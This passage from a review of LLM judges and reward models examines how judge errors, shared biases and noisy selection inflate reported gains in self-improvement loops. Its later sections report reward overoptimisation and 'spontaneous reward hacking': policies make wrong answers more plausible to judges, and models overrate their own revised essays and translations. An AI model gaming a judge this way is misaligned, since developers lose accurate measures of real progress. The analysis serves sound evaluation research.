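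The correction also lowers the human figures, so two people who agree 63% of the time have a kappa of about 0.45. GPT-4 therefore still did about as well as a person, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.51 may be close to the best any judge could achieve on these labels. This makes MT-Bench a poor test of strong judges. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 span almost two years of development, yet their kappas are nearly identical, at 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457.

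### Tests with a right answer

Researchers can avoid much of this disagreement by using pairs in which one answer is clearly better. RewardBench, described in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), has 2,985 prompts in four areas: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, with human-verified labels. Others pair working code with buggy code or test whether a model refuses when it should. Each prompt comes with two answers, so random guessing scores 50%.

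Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) designed *JudgeBench* to be harder. They had GPT-4o attempt difficult questions with known answers several times each, kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. They reasoned that a model that can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Because one model wrote both answers, the judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

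Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. This is partly because they deliberately chose questions that were hard for GPT-4o, and they acknowledge that the set may be unusually difficult for it. Reward models scored between 59% and 64%, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

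*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model four answers to each prompt instead of two, usually with only one correct, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users. The prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following exact instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Some prompts have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these, a reward model does well if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gap among its scores for the right ones.

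Some labels in RewardBench 2 are more reliable than others. A program checked whether answers followed exact instructions, and the researchers checked every mathematics item by hand. For factual accuracy, two LLMs labelled each answer, and the researchers kept the answers on which both agreed and inspected a sample. If both LLMs make the same factual error, a judge that also makes it will be scored as correct.

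Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest score in 2025, at 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5%. Scores were lowest on exact instructions, where even the Skywork model got only 66.3% right. Scores have since risen. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists two results for each judge on what appears to be the same benchmark, and both are about 94% for the Chinese model Kimi-K3 and for Google's much smaller Gemma-4-31B.

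### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

Norman and colleagues ran all 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and the original RewardBench. The table shows kappa for six of the judges, with each one's rank among all 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
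| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. A developer who chose it for its agreement with people would get one of the study's worst judges at spotting wrong answers. Some of the movement in rank matters less because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together that a small difference can shift a judge by several places. But the drop on JudgeBench is large, and Llama's 66.4% accuracy there is not far above guessing.

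The JudgeBench column also shows how much judges have improved. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the older GPT-4o. These percentages come from one judgment per pair, so they aren't directly comparable with Tan and colleagues' stricter scores. Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted the newer models' built-in reasoning, so these models may judge better in normal use.

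Kappa also has a weakness: when all the correct labels are the same, it is zero even for a perfect judge, because the formula attributes all of the judge's agreement to chance. This problem appeared in these tests because the usual software for running LLM judges on RewardBench puts the better answer first in every pair. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order to get meaningful kappa values.

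### Asking the same judge again

LLMs normally choose each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most probable next word and so give the same output for the same input. In practice, providers process many requests together on changing hardware, and the resulting tiny rounding differences are thought to be enough to change some of a judge's verdicts.

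In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini both compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. These inconsistent verdicts were concentrated in a minority of questions. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but on one reasoning question it was 56%. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so order bias may explain part of the inconsistency. At temperature 0, the judges' average rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

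Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes a judge's verdicts more consistent, but slowly. A single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. The vote can only recover the verdict the judge usually gives, which may be wrong. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, which repeating the original prompt would not reveal.

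These pairs were deliberately close in quality, and both judges are small. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested larger judges on whole benchmarks, with ten runs each at temperature 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Across the four judges, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The effect on overall results was small for Gemini. The same models ranked at the top in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Changed verdicts partly cancel out because some turn wins into losses and others do the reverse. If 25 of 500 verdicts (5%) change in random directions, the total typically shifts by about five wins, or one percentage point. This noise matters more when a self-improvement loop keeps a change because it raised the score by a point or two. The two Sonnet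 judges were less stable, and the models in their top three or top five changed in roughly half the comparisons between runs.

Switching judges changed the results more than rerunning the same judge. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should be better, for instance because it is a newer or larger version. Gemini confirmed 12 of these expectations in every run, but only 8 held for all the judges that tested them. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, although some of that disagreement may come from answers cut short by a length limit.

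A judge can give consistent verdicts and still judge poorly. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, but its kappa on JudgeBench was the third lowest among all 21 judges.

### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the RAND Corporation that tests a judge on edited versions of the material it will score. Some edits do not change the correct verdict, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing the text or making it longer. Others reverse it, such as rewriting an acceptable answer so that it breaks the rubric. A judge needs to pass both kinds of test, because one that gave every answer the same score would look perfectly stable on the harmless edits.

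One study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and a Claude model on four benchmarks covering harmful requests, student essays and the behaviour of AI agents. None of the models was reliable throughout. Three of the benchmarks included layout changes, which altered only spaces, blank lines and indentation but led to the lowest average scores on two of the three.

In the agent test, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of 32 transcripts correctly, but overall accuracy doesn't capture the difference in their mistakes. Claude recognised 15 of the 16 transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric, but caught only 11 of the 16 edited to violate it. Gemini caught 14 of the 16 violations but accepted only 12 of the 16 good transcripts. If these judges supplied a reward, Claude would reward bad work more often than Gemini, which would more often withhold reward from good work.

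These numbers are very rough, because Dev and colleagues used only 10 to 16 original items per benchmark to limit cost and allow manual checks. A judge that gets 7 of 10 items right could have a true accuracy between about 35% and 93%. The essay results also look worse than they are, because the judges often missed the expected score on a scale from 1 to 6, but GPT-4o's scores differed from it by only 0.23 points on average. The results support testing a judge on the developer's own task more strongly than they support choosing any particular judge.

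### Selecting answers and training on them

For self-improvement, a judge's benchmark score matters only if it predicts what happens when the judge supplies the reward. Benchmark scores predict results well in best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Malik and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, most of them with checkable answers, and used each of 113 reward models to select among the answers. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its selections was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar relationship for its own benchmark in programming and mathematics.

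This is encouraging but not surprising, because best-of-N and the benchmark involve almost the same task, in which the reward model chooses among existing answers. Training differs because it also changes which answers the policy writes.

Malik and colleagues therefore trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. Most decent reward models brought the policy to about the DPO level, whether they scored 49.8 or 68.5 on RewardBench 2. The benchmark could identify bad reward models but could not predict which of the good ones would train the best policy.

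Some high-scoring reward models did worse than that. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the policy, which came from the Tulu family, even though both families descend from the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the recipe for a high-scoring reward model to train their own from the policy's model family, instead of downloading the finished one.

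This experiment may have made training look safer than it is, because for each reward model the researchers reported the best policy from any point in training and across a range of settings. If a policy improved and then got worse as it learned to exploit the reward model, the reported number would show only the improvement. A developer whose only measure is the reward model wouldn't know when to stop training.

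The earlier *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among the best reward models of 2024, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results of training with those models. Developers may have been tuning reward models to the benchmark by then. Malik and colleagues saw a possible sign of this, since scores on the old and new benchmarks matched less closely for outside developers' reward models than for those Malik's team had trained.

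### Why an accurate reward model can teach poorly

Accuracy measures only whether the better answer gets the higher score, not by how much. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and others, which found that training also depends on how much the reward varies among the policy's answers to the same prompt.

Suppose a policy writes three answers of increasing quality, and a reward model scores them 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. The ranking is perfect, but the training signal is very weak. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the update for each answer depends on how far its reward lies above or below the average, and here no reward is more than 0.01 away. The KL penalty makes this worse, because with β = 0.1 even the optimal policy raises the odds of the second answer over the first by a factor of only e^(0.01/0.1), or 1.11. A reward model that scored the answers 0, 2 and 1 would put the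 best two in the wrong order, but it would quickly train the policy to avoid the worst one.

Accuracy also weights random and consistent mistakes equally, although random ones partly cancel out in training, which may have happened with Lee and colleagues' weaker labeller. A more accurate labeller could even produce a worse policy if its few mistakes are all biased in the same direction.

### Problems the judge can't solve

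Earlier experiments on questions with checkable answers found that models judge best on the tasks they do best. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) looked for the same link within a task by testing whether a model is a worse judge of the answers it can't improve.

The researchers took 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming and mathematics, with answers by OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash inserted faults into the answers, such as a reversed condition or a missing step. The small model Qwen3-8B then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a comment explaining how to fix it and once without. The researchers kept the 574 cases in which the revision made with the comment fixed the fault and the other revision did not. A good judge should always prefer the revision that fixed the fault.

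Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 87.7% in cases where it could also repair the fault without help, and 72.2% where it had needed the comment to do so. The difference of 15.5 points might mean that one gap in ability causes both failures, or that some faults are harder for any model to notice. Either explanation would be a problem for a self-rewarding loop.

A somewhat stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not solve the problem. It preferred the repaired answer in 80.9% of Qwen's cases. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions, Pro's accuracy fell to 54.6%, almost exactly Flash's own accuracy in judging them. Ties counted as mistakes, so 54.6% is better than guessing, but the judge still failed to prefer the only working answer nearly half the time.

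When the damage was the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the original over the damaged one in more than 96% of cases. It did worse when both answers had also been revised. Revisions made without the comment contained more changes to tone, concision and formatting, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that these changes distracted the judge from the remaining fault.

When the test was repeated with comments from real chatbot users, the judge chose the repaired answer in only 34% of Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. These figures deserve less weight because a model labelled which revisions had fixed the problem, and its labels agreed poorly with a human check on the real comments (κ = 0.24), though they agreed well on the artificial faults (κ = 0.81).

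Judges can also fail on problems they are able to solve. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 graded incorrect solutions to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when it worked out its own solution before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and was then given that solution as a reference. The wrong solutions had apparently misled it. This suggests that a self-improvement loop could use a simple safeguard, having the judge answer the question before it sees the policy's attempt, though that can't help when the judge's own answer is wrong.

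### Compared with what?

People make mistakes too, so a judge's errors should be compared with theirs. In the MT-Bench study, two people disagreed on 19% of comparisons even with ties removed. When people who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its verdict, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own in 34%. Some had probably missed something that GPT-4 detected, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people who were right to begin with.

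Human labels become less useful as answers get harder to judge. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers with limited time can't reliably check a complicated proof or program and may choose whatever looks more plausible. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare the revised answers, but gave up because the answers were long and covered so many specialist subjects. For many tasks, the realistic alternative to an LLM judge is a slow and expensive expert, or a program that can check only part of what matters.

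Judges have also improved. On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.606 for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875. A criticism based on a 2023 or 2024 judge may no longer apply, and results from small, cheap judges are weak evidence about the best ones.

However, the policies have improved too. GPT-4o wrote the JudgeBench answers in 2024, so a 2026 judge tested on them has to find the mistakes of a much weaker model, whereas in a self-rewarding loop it has to find its own. By the reasoning behind JudgeBench, a fair test of a new judge would use new answer pairs built from questions that the judge sometimes gets wrong.

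Even a new set would miss the effect of training, because the models that wrote the benchmark answers were not trained to please the judge being tested. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of ordinary pairs but on 40% of pairs where one answer ends by repeating itself, like answer B in the dough example. If such pairs make up 2% of a benchmark, the judge scores 94%. Training rewards the repetition, so it becomes more common. Once these pairs make up 80% of what the policy produces, the same judge is right 51% of the time.

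## Theory: how shared errors and selection inflate a measured gain

The same kind of arithmetic works for a judge that accepts or rejects answers one at a time. Its pass rate, the share of answers it accepts, combines right answers that deserved to pass with wrong ones that didn't. Let a be the policy's accuracy, T the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and F its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

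pass rate = a · T + (1 − a) · F

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 mathematics questions and gets 200 right. The judge accepts 96% of the right answers (192) and 65% of the wrong ones (520), for a pass rate of 71%. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so the judge accepts 91% of them (728). The pass rate rises to 92%, but the policy still gets only 200 questions right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses this formula and reports similar rates measured in a training experiment.

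The formula also shows that such a judge's pass rate rises little with real progress. Each wrong answer that becomes right raises the expected number of passes by T − F, which is only 0.31 with the original rates. A ten-point rise in accuracy alone would therefore raise the pass rate by about three points, while a ten-point rise in the false-positive rate alone would raise it by eight.

Subtracting the accuracy from the pass rate gives the judge–truth gap:

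gap = (1 − a) · F − a · (1 − T)

The second term is the share of all answers that are right but rejected, so it can only reduce the gap. F can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a. In the example, this limit is 80 points, and the gap grows from 51 to 72. The limit is lower for a more accurate policy, but even for one that is right 90% of the time it is 10 points, which is more than many reported gains.

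No experiment could falsify the ceiling in this form, because a pass rate can't be higher than 100%, though Zhou calls the ceiling falsifiable. The testable version uses the policy's accuracy before training. It holds if training leaves accuracy about the same, and it could fail if accuracy drops. If the policy in the example fell from 20% to 10% accuracy, the gap could reach 90 points. The formula also requires every answer to be either right or wrong, which makes it hard to apply to an essay or a conversation.

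### A bias that the audit grader shares

A careful developer would audit the gain with a different grader. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues work out what happens when that grader shares part of the development judge's bias. They split each score into parts:

development score = u + b + noise

audit score = u + λ · b + other noise

Here u is the system's true quality and b is the amount by which the development judge systematically overrates it. The coefficient λ measures how much of that bias the audit grader shares. It is 1 for the same judge used in the same way and 0 for a grader whose errors have nothing to do with b. If we subtract the starting system's audit score from the final system's, and the audit noise averages out to zero, we get

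audited gain = true gain + λ · (growth in b)

Suppose training improves a policy by 2 points and increases the development judge's bias towards the policy by 10 points. An audit grader with λ = 0.5 would measure a gain of 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 points.

An error that favours both versions equally cancels out, so only growth in the bias inflates the measured gain. But a loop that keeps whatever scores highest tends to make the bias grow, because a point of b raises the score as much as a point of u. If b and u are independent and normally distributed with equal variance across candidates, half of the expected gain in score from selection is bias. That share rises as real improvements become harder to find.

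Chen and colleagues also give a minimum for the inflation when every accepted change increases the bias. With λ = 0.5 and eight accepted changes that each add at least one point of bias, the audit overstates the gain by at least four points.

Held-out questions don't remove this term, because the policy's habits carry over to new questions. Increasing the audit from 200 to 20,000 questions would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centered on 7, when the true gain is 2.

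Comparing the two graders' scores doesn't reveal the true gain either. On fresh questions, the measured gain in this example would be 12 points with the development judge and 7 with the audit grader. Those figures would result if the true gain were 7 points and the bias had grown by 5, with none of it shared by the audit grader, or if the policy had become 3 points worse and the bias had grown by 15, with two thirds of it shared. The five-point difference, like a preference-leakage score, reflects only the bias that the graders don't share, so an audit needs an outside reference.

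*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ranking with a single judge. Without trusted labels, a correction for bias depends on an assumption that the judge's verdicts can't confirm. The paper proposes using a few trusted labels to test that assumption separately for each judge, task and suspected bias. An evaluator who controls how answers are presented can also include paired versions of them in the comparisons.

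Chen and colleagues' model is deliberately simple. It puts both graders on a common scale, which requires more than ranking systems in the same order, because graders who agree on the order can still disagree on the size of every gain. It also treats the bias as one quantity with one coefficient. A real grader might share the development judge's preference for markdown but not its preference for length, and the amount it shares could change as the policy changes. In a self-rewarding loop, the judge changes too, so its scores from different rounds are not on a common scale.

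The measured gain can also be too small. If a developer adds a penalty for length and the policy stops padding its answers, b falls, and a grader that favors long answers will understate the improvement. Few studies measure either λ or the growth in b, so the equation is more useful for deciding what an audit has to rule out than for correcting a published result.

### Why more judges may not help

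A panel of judges works well when its members make unrelated mistakes. Zhou argues that judges without a reference answer all respond to how plausible an answer looks, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look implausible, and each of three judges accepts 10% of them. The other half look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. But all three accept 0.1% of the implausible answers and 72.9% of the plausible ones, or 36.5% of all wrong answers. A majority vote accepts 2.8% of the implausible answers and 97.2% of the plausible ones, which averages to 50%, so it rejects no more wrong answers than a single judge does.

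If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the unanimous panel accepts 72.9% of them and the majority vote 97.2%. Zhou proves more generally that making wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the false-positive rate of any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. The proof assumes that each judge is at least as likely to accept an answer when it looks more plausible, and that the judges' votes are otherwise independent.

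The measurements support the idea that judges share mistakes. Before any self-play training, Zhou had three models judge wrong answers that the small model Qwen3-4B gave to grade-school math questions. Qwen3-4B itself accepted 65%, Llama 3.1 8B 48% and Gemma 3 12B 76%. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 24% of the time, but they did so 44% of the time. Requiring all three to agree also lowered the acceptance of right answers, from about 96% for Qwen alone to 75%. The panel was therefore stricter than Qwen but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the gap between the two acceptance rates was 31 points for both.

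The panel helped more on programming. Its three judges unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, whereas the strictest judge alone accepted 26%. The panel's rate was still about 2.4 times what it would be if the judges were independent. Judges with partly different blind spots can catch some of each other's mistakes, an effect that a model with a single plausibility signal leaves out.

The effective number of independent judges is a way to summarise this dependence. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

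n / ( 1 + (n − 1) · ρ )

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.4 provide 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1, effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes for nine judges from seven model families, and almost no benefit from going beyond five judges. Those judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, so the figure may differ for other kinds of judging.

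*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat higher number, 3.5 effective judges in a panel of ten open-weight models. The shared errors had no simple explanation in model family, prompt style or training seed, although judges from the same family shared noticeably more errors on one dataset. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, a developer who treats the 1,000 votes as independent will report far too small a margin of error. These calculations measure the panel's independence, not its accuracy, so one excellent judge may still be better than ten mediocre ones.

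The argument about plausibility does not apply if a panel member checks correctness by some means other than plausibility and can reject an answer. A test suite does this by running the program. A judge may also do it by working out its own answer first, which the optimisation experiments test.

### Keeping the best of many noisy scores

A loop can report a gain even if its grader has no bias. Suppose a developer tries 99 changes that don't affect a system's true performance, and scores the original and each changed version on a finite set of questions. Some versions will score higher than the original by chance. If the loop keeps a change whenever it beats the current best score, the reported score can rise but never fall.

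Chen and colleagues calculate how often this happens. The loop accepts the first change if it scores higher than the original, which has a probability of 1/2. It accepts the second only if that change has the highest of the first three scores, which has a probability of 1/3, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

This comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. A log may therefore list four accepted improvements even if none of them is real.

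The size of the false gain depends on the noise. With 99 proposals and normally distributed errors, the expected gain is 2.51 standard deviations. If the true accuracy is 70% and each version answers 100 questions, the standard deviation is about 4.6 points, so the loop would report a gain of about 11.5 points on average. An unbiased audit on fresh questions would show an average gain of zero.

This example exaggerates the false gain in most real loops because it assumes independent errors. Loops usually score every version on the same questions, so an unusually easy set helps all of them and part of the error cancels. At a correlation of 0.75, the false gain halves to about 5.7 points. With perfectly correlated errors, the versions that make no difference would all tie, and the loop would accept none of them. Chen and colleagues present the calculation as a reference point, not as a limit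 on what real loops can do.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied the effect in practice. In their main experiment, Qwen2.5 models rewrote the instructions that guided their own answers when classifying questions, sorting messages from bank customers and solving grade-school mathematics problems. Each round produced up to four new versions of the instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small selection set. A program scored the answers against known correct ones, so judge bias can't explain the results.

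They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran each of four combinations of model and task eight times, measuring true progress on 600 held-out questions. The final score on the selection set was higher than held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On the banking task, scores on the smaller set rose by an average of 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

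Some of the gains were real. On question classification, even the loops with 16 selection questions improved held-out accuracy by about 14 points. Larger selection sets raised the true gain there to 24 points for the smaller of two models and 20 for the larger, but did not clearly help on mathematics. In a separate test of GEPA, a program that optimises prompts, the gain was also partly real. With 16 validation questions, its validation score on question classification rose by 38.8 points, about twice the true gain of 19.2. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this inflation applies only to the scores it uses internally.

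Hu and Tang's model predicts the size of the overstatement for the best candidate in a round, before considering whether the loop accepts it:

overstatement = (1 − h) · s · κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, h is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of candidates. For four candidates, κ is about 1.03. If s is 10 points and h is 0.3, the winner's measured gain overstates its real gain by (1 − 0.3) × 10 × 1.03, or about 7 points.

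The researchers then extended the model to accepted changes, whose gains are overstated more because the loop discards changes that scored poorly by chance. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the researchers observed 9.1. Its predictions were much less accurate in individual settings. On the banking task, for example, it predicted 7.0 points and the actual overstatement was 12.9, although that comparison includes only a handful of accepted changes.

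The model also assumes a fresh selection set each round, while most loops reuse one. Reuse can lead a loop to accept fewer changes, because a version that got a lucky score is harder to beat. In Hu and Tang's experiment with 16 questions, each further change after the first accepted one was overstated by an average of 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted for fresh questions. They say this is consistent with a lucky version blocking later ones, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

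Stricter rules for accepting changes did not produce better systems. Under one rule, the best candidate on half of the selection set had to win again on the other half. With 16 questions, the final system scored 1.6 points lower than the one produced by keeping the best scorer, a difference that could be due to chance. A small audit was more useful for measuring progress. Scoring the original and final versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

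Selection noise and judge bias need different remedies, and a loop can have both. Suppose the policy from the earlier example, with a true gain of 2 points and a 10-point increase in bias, also gained 4 points by luck on the selection questions.

| How the developer measures the gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Development judge, selection questions | 2 + 10 + 4 = 16 |
| Development judge, fresh questions | 2 + 10 = 12 |
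| Grader that shares half the bias, fresh questions | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Grader that shares none of the bias, fresh questions | 2 |

An independent grader removes the bias caused by shared errors. But if it is used to select among many versions on the same few questions, the measured gain will still be inflated by luck, even if the grader is perfectly independent. Testing the selected version on fresh questions removes that luck.

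### How many human labels a judge can save

Developers can also keep a biased judge and correct it with human labels. The judge scores thousands of answers, people check a random sample, and the developer uses the difference to adjust the judge's figure. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), cited in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), state a limit on this approach in their title, "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data", meaning that the judge helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

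If a judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, the best linear correction reduces the number of human labels needed to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the number needed without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Suppose the policy is right on 900 of 1,000 answers, and the judge is right in 900 of its 1,000 verdicts. The most helpful judge with that accuracy would make all its mistakes on right answers, accepting 800 of them and rejecting the other 100 along with the 100 wrong ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and the developer still needs 56% as many human labels. More generally, if the policy is right more than half the time and the judge is no more accurate than the policy, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of two, provided its verdicts are not negatively correlated with the truth.

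The reduction in labels can be much larger if the judge is better than the policy. If the policy is right half the time and the judge misjudges 3% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, ρ² is 0.88 and the developer needs about 12% as many labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over human-only evaluation when accuracy is near 50%, and that the advantage grows with the judge's reliability. The calculation also assumes that people label a random sample. In the 900-answer example, a developer could need even fewer labels by having people check only the rejected answers, but would first have to know that the judge never accepts a wrong one.

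Self-improvement adds a further problem, because the correction has to work for two versions of the system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, since a correction that suits one model may not suit the other. In the mathematics example at the start of this section, a developer who measured the judge's error rates before training could solve the pass-rate formula for accuracy:

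a = (pass rate − F) / (T − F)

Before training, this formula gives the correct 20%. After training, with the old false-positive rate of 0.65, it gives (0.92 − 0.65) / (0.96 − 0.65), or 87%, although accuracy hasn't changed. To avoid this mistake, the developer would need new human labels for the trained policy's answers.

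## Optimisation experiments: what happens when training pushes on the judge

Optimisation experiments test whether training changes a policy's answers in ways that mislead the judge. Researchers score the policy with the judge or reward model used to train it, and again with a separate measure.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran an influential early experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold model's score rose for a while and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimisation.

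If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under best-of-N selection follows

gold score = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets. In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. In the version with d inside the brackets, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting value when d reaches 5. A developer who saw only the small model's score could not tell that the peak had passed.

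Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If a reward model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking answers with higher scores would still improve quality, though by less than the scores indicated. The reward models' errors must therefore have a different structure. For example, they may grow as the policy's answers become less like the training data. Larger reward models and more labels both led to better gold scores. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

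More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. It grows roughly in proportion to

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further movement risks overoptimisation without offering more gain. The formula fitted their experiments closely, again with a large reward model as the gold standard. It implies that cheap labels soon bring diminishing returns. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises log M by half and the achievable gain by only about 22%. Their labels came from the gold model itself, with random noise at worst, so the result doesn't cover a labeller with a consistent bias.

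Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates to measure quality. A length correction during training did not eliminate it and may have made it worse.

### Rising scores without any training

In self-refinement, a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own output while its weights stay the same. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge for five rounds of edits to 23 college application essays. Three people rated each version using the same rubric as the model. GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell.

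A second GPT-3.5 judge, which was given each essay on its own, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the first judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge were given different numbers of earlier drafts. The inflation therefore depended on the history that the author and judge shared, as well as on the kinds of essay the model scores highly, and grading each draft in a fresh conversation might remove much of it. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its later drafts rose.

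In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) followed six models through ten rounds of refinement. GPT-4 initially overrated its translations from Yoruba by 8.06 points on a 25-point scale, and by 14.6 after ten rounds. Gemini's overrating grew from 9.62 to 17.6 points. In one example, GPT-4 and a human rater both scored the first translation −11, where 0 is perfect. Two revisions later, the human score was still −11, but GPT-4's score had risen to 0.

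These figures depend on one graduate student's ratings of 50 examples. The procedure also kept a revision only if the model's own score improved, so some of the inflation may come from selecting scores that were high by chance, as in Hu and Tang's loops. Even so, the student found no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations.

### Making wrong answers more convincing

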